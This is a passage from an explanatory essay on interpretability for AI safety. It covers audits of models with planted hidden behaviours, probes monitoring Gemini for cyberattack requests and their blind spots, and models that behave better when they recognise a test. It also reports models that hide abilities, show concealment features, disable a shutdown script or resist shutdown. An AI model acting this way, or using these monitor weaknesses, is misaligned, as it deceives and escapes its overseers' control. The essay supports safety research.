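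The auditor could talk to each model and, in most versions of the test, use one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of each model with each tool.

The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of audits with conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. With this tool, a second language model wrote many different openings, and the audited model continued them as plain text instead of as a conversation.

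The tools that read or altered activations helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. There, they raised the auditor's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With models that had received the stronger training, the same tools made the auditor slightly less successful than conversation alone.

One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. In one model, the auditor found it in only one of 16 audits with conversation alone, but in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI policy as a topic to ask about. With two tools that used only text, the auditor found it in 15 of 16. In another case, the model cheated on programming tests, and the autoencoder showed features for programming competitions. The auditor asked general questions about puzzles instead and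 missed the cheating.

Text-based tools may do well partly because the models' flaws show in their text. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of 163 clinical models with planted biases, such as those about race, gender or age. Audits of a model's text found its bias more often when the model expressed it more often (correlation 0.79). Analyzing activations could add most when a flaw does not show in the text, but evidence of success is scarcest in those cases. Planted flaws may also be unusually easy to find, because narrow training changes only a small, interpretable part of a model's representations.

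An unsuccessful search is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Suppose that half of all models have a flaw, and that an audit finds it 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After one audit that finds nothing, the probability of a flaw falls only from 50% to about 30%. After 16 audits that find nothing, it would be about one in a million if the audits were independent.

But repeated audits tend to miss the same things. Using only conversation, the auditor found the planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits and the tendency to agree with mistaken users in only 17 of 64. More audits of the same kind would therefore provide less reassurance than the same number of independent audits.

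In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report a blind test in which a team tried to identify models that were hiding their abilities. The team classified only one of five models correctly at first and two of five with more tools, and could offer no quantitative guarantees.

### Monitoring for a known kind of request

Building a monitor is easier than auditing a model, because the monitor's designers know what to look for. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The simplest probe multiplies each of a token's activations by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and averages the scores of all the tokens. For a model with 4,096 activations per layer, such as Llama-3.1-8B, this takes 4,096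 weights, about one two-millionth of the number in the model. The designers train the probe on examples of harmful and harmless requests, without needing to know how the model would carry out an attack.

Averaging token scores works badly for long prompts. If a 100-token attack scores 10 per token and the other 900,000 tokens score 0, the average is only about 0.001. In tests, a simple averaging probe missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts. Kramár and colleagues designed a probe that averages the scores within windows of ten tokens, giving more weight to relevant tokens, and uses the highest average. It missed 3%, even though they trained it only on short prompts.

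The table compares this probe with a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that reads and judges each request. The probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much to run, because it uses activations that the monitored model has already computed.

| Type of error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless short questions about security | 6.7% | 14.1% |
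| Missed short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks that develop over a conversation | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks disguised in a story | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Overall weighted error | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The overall error counts a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare. If one request in 100,000 were an attack, a false-alarm rate of 0.7% would produce about 700 false alarms for every attack. Because missed attacks count for less, the overall error is low even though the rate of missed attacks is high in some categories.

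Combining the two methods gave better results than using either alone, although the difference is uncertain. The probe classified the clear cases and passed the remaining 8% to the language model. Google has used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also recommends using probes as a first check, followed by one that takes more computation. Its probes are designed to detect conversations in which a mistake could seriously harm the user. On unfamiliar data, they ranked a random high-stakes conversation above a random ordinary one more than 91% of the time on average.

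These probes are useful without a mechanistic explanation, but they become less reliable when requests differ from the examples they were trained on. Kramár and colleagues found that their methods did not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor. A probe for hidden deception would also need reliable examples of deception to learn from, and a model that deceives people well would provide few.

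### Evidence from inside models before release

Developers also use partial knowledge of a model's internals to check their own safety tests. If a model recognises that it is being tested, its good behaviour may not carry over to real use. This became a concern with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, when its rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to zero. When Lindsey's team subtracted a vector associated with recognising tests from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda's team uses this as its main example of how interpretability can help without a complete explanation.

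Anthropic (2026) also assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognised when it was being tested, and published the results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. According to results quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppressing this awareness made the model cooperate modestly more often with misuse and with harmful instructions from an application's developers, but barely changed most other results.

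The system card offers two interpretations. The model may be more likely to help with misuse in real life than ordinary tests suggest. Alternatively, checking whether a request is a test may be one way the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also make this check outside tests. The blogger thinks it should be fairly easy to find out which is right.

Nanda's team raises a third possibility about Sonnet 4.5. The vector may also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, so that changing it causes the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. The team doubts this but thinks it is important to check. The intervention reliably shows that the behaviour changes, but explaining why requires knowing what else the vector affects.

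Anthropic also monitored activations at scale for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. It used transcripts from reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks well. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the system card, a program selected transcripts in which a feature's activation reached the 99th percentile. In one, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active as the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them.

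The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* also mentions features for concealment and avoiding suspicion. TechRadar reports Lindsey's finding that such signals did not always appear in the model's responses.

A feature is useful here if it helps people find transcripts worth reading, even if it does not precisely describe the model's motives. But a percentile threshold always selects some transcripts, even if nothing is wrong, so the number selected does not measure how often the model misbehaves. The method also needs a feature for the relevant behaviour.

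### What each goal requires

How hard prediction is depends on the question. Gao and colleagues needed only one circuit to predict that their sparse transformer would close long nested lists incorrectly. Predicting how often a model will fail in any way requires considering everything that could cause a failure. In the table, prediction therefore means a claim about a whole range of inputs.

| Goal | What the explanation has to cover | Best current evidence |
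|---|---|---|
| Find one flaw | One input or mechanism, which researchers can then check | An auditor found planted behaviours in up to 58.0% of audits (Sheshadri and colleagues) |
| Explain one output | The main causes on that input, with a limit on the effect of the rest | Researchers using attribution graphs gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried |
| Monitor for a known property | A signal that accompanies the property on the inputs that occur in use | A probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for a language model (Kramár and colleagues) |
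| Change a behaviour | A part that controls the behaviour, with a limit on side effects | Suppressing awareness of tests changed the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but the reason is uncertain |
| Predict behaviour on new inputs | The same outputs as the network across the whole range of new inputs | ARC's estimates from the weights of trained recurrent networks match sampling only for networks with up to 32 weights |
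| Guarantee that a property is absent | Everything that could produce the property on any permitted input; for hidden deception, this includes internal steps | Proofs limit the errors of small networks, but blind tests on language models provide no guarantee (Taylor and colleagues) |

The first four goals can be reached by understanding only part of a network, although the limits on other causes and side effects become hard to establish when the stakes are high. None of the evidence for these goals shows that a large language model is free of unknown dangerous behaviour.

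### Should researchers still aim for full understanding?

In December 2025, Nanda's team announced that it had stopped pursuing near-complete reverse engineering. It now chooses concrete tasks whose results would show progress towards making advanced AI safe, and tries the simplest methods first. The team's best argument for this change is its experience with sparse autoencoders, which it spent much of 2024 on. Researchers found designs with lower reconstruction error, but nobody knew what a given reduction in error would allow people to do.

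The team had expected classifiers built from a few readable features to work better than others on unfamiliar data, but in practical tests they mostly did not. It still considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody was looking for. When researchers already know which behaviour they want to study, it recommends collecting examples of it.

Simple methods can also be enough to explain strange behaviour. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems, and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. Researchers read the model's written reasoning, without examining its activations, and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutting down took priority, it always complied. However, other researchers found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even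 after this clarification.

One objection is that nobody can plan important discoveries by asking in advance what they will be used for. A critic of the announcement gave the examples of Newton and Darwin, who could not have predicted the consequences of their theories. Nanda's team agrees that some researchers should do open-ended work, but expects too many people to choose it because they enjoy it. Researchers could also get better at the chosen task without getting closer to the real goal. The team warns about this and recommends checking regularly whether the task is still a good substitute for that goal.

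Leo Gao, who worked on the weight-sparse transformers, defends the ambitious aim. He compares testing a model's behaviour to finding a fault in a program by printing a few values at a time. Each test gives only a little information, and together they may mislead. A debugger shows what happens inside the program and can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Knowing the mechanism would be especially useful when two explanations predict the same visible behaviour, such as when a model may be pretending to share its developers' aims.

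Gao also argues that people who understand why a safety method works can better predict when it will fail on new kinds of AI. As evidence of progress, he cites a 2022 study in which the circuit for a simple language task contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. The sparse transformers perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, since the sparse transformers are new networks that researchers trained to be easy to interpret.

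He hopes researchers can build a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and use the patterns they find in it to build an interpretable GPT-2. He admits that full understanding may be impossible and that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can think of. He sees this as a reason to value rigorous work more, since there is plenty of progress left to measure.

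One critic replied that no person could hold all the details of a large network in mind. A more modest aim would be to answer any particular question, given enough time. But to be certain of the answer, the person would still have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the network, which again requires proving an absence. If Gao wants only well-supported answers, the critic sees little difference between his aim and the pragmatic one.

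Even well-supported answers are hard to get, because networks can compensate when researchers disable a component, and some attention heads work against the answer the network gives. These difficulties are a strong argument against expecting certainty, but a weaker one against Gao's comparison with a debugger, which helps programmers find faults even if they never prove that a program has none.

### The objection from complex systems

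In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that the search for a complete mechanistic explanation starts at the wrong level. Meteorologists predict the weather without following every molecule, and psychologists explain decisions without measuring every neuron's contribution. In such complex systems, huge numbers of parts interact weakly and produce patterns that no small group of them would show. Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI models should be studied the same way, beginning with patterns of activity across many neurons.

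They doubt that anyone could reduce terabytes of weights to an explanation of about a paragraph. If that were possible, they say, developers might be able to replace the model with a much simpler and more efficient one. They also argue that a short explanation would leave out the unusual cases where risks often arise.

Their historical evidence includes several methods that had seemed promising. One method highlights the parts of an image that matter most to a network's decision, but a 2020 study found that randomising some of the network's layers barely changed the results. In 2021, researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different dataset. In a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, researchers took months to find a group of components involved in one task,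 and these components worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

These failures are good reasons to distrust explanations that researchers have tested on only one set of examples. The argument about length is weaker, because an explanation far longer than a paragraph could still be useful to a program, or to a person who reads only the relevant part. A short explanation also might not lead to a more efficient model, because it may be slow to run, as AlphaZero's training recipe is.

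The approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer, summarizing patterns across many neurons, can miss a rare mechanism just as easily as a summary of circuits can. Statistical descriptions work well for gases because no one has arranged the molecules to behave differently in one rare case, but training can arrange a network's weights this way, as it does when researchers plant a secret trigger.

In May 2025, Hendrycks and Hiscott described the practical returns from interpretability as "roughly nonexistent". Anthropic and Google have since put activations to practical use, so this description is too strong. But several of these successes rely on probes and steering vectors, which use patterns across many neurons without explaining how the network produces them. This supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's preferred approach, and they may be right that many uses do not require a complete mechanism.

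### Does generalisation imply understandable structure?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a reason to think the mechanism may not be hopelessly complicated. To generalise, or do well on inputs it has not seen before, a network has to use regularities in its training data, which reflect regularities in the world. For example, one equation and a starting position can replace a long list of measurements of a pendulum. A network that has learned this kind of regularity contains structure that someone could in principle describe more briefly. Networks trained on random data, by contrast, can memorise it but never learn to generalise.

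The argument makes it plausible that trained networks contain structure, but not that people can understand it. The claim that people can understand it is called the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong version of the principle applies to everything important about a network, and the weaker version to most of what is important. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the principle to the fact that any universal computer can simulate any other. Perhaps minds above a certain level can similarly explain one another, if they have enough time, good tools and external memory.

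The comparison shows what kind of theorem would be useful but is not evidence that such a theorem exists. Someone could simulate a network with pencil and paper for thousands of years without understanding it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that researchers still need to define the classes of intelligence that could explain one another.

Even the strong version might not let researchers rule out a hidden trigger. It concerns the knowledge that helps a network generalise, whereas a trigger such as a memorised password is an arbitrary exception. People might understand every general method a network uses and still have to search for exceptions. The weaker version would leave a larger gap, because the part nobody understood could include a rare but dangerous behaviour.

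### The facts that would settle the disagreement

Much of the debate is about how to divide limited time and money. Nanda's team wants reverse engineering to continue as one approach among several, and the critic of Gao's position supports most of the projects Gao describes. Hendrycks and Hiscott want to reduce investment in mechanistic work but not end it.

They disagree partly about how much of a network has a clear structure. Nanda's team thinks that a network's main tendencies come from readable structure, but that a long tail of increasingly obscure rules also affects its performance. Partial methods may catch most dangerous behaviour if it comes mostly from the readable structure, but if it can arise in the tail, a model could pass every current test and still be dangerous. Larger sparse autoencoders find concepts that smaller ones left in their errors, so some of the apparent disorder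 is structure that researchers had missed. Nobody knows how much disorder would remain in a large language model.

Researchers also disagree about how closely future AI will resemble current language models. Nanda's team expects the first truly dangerous systems to be similar if they arrive soon, which would make methods tested on current models more valuable. Gao expects advanced AI to look very different and therefore values general knowledge of mechanisms more. Results from Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that methods can be difficult to transfer even between similar models. All 56 of their models came from the same original, yet tools that helped audit some of them made audits of others less successful.

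The pragmatic argument also depends on how much time remains, since a slow research programme is less useful if dangerous systems arrive before it finishes. Experiments on networks could show whether understanding one network makes the next easier to understand, though not how much time remains. Gao expects recurring patterns to reduce the work, whereas Hendrycks and Hiscott expect detailed analysis to become less practical as models grow. A direct test would be to explain one small language model completely and then measure how much this reduces the work of explaining a larger one, but nobody has yet completely explained a small one.
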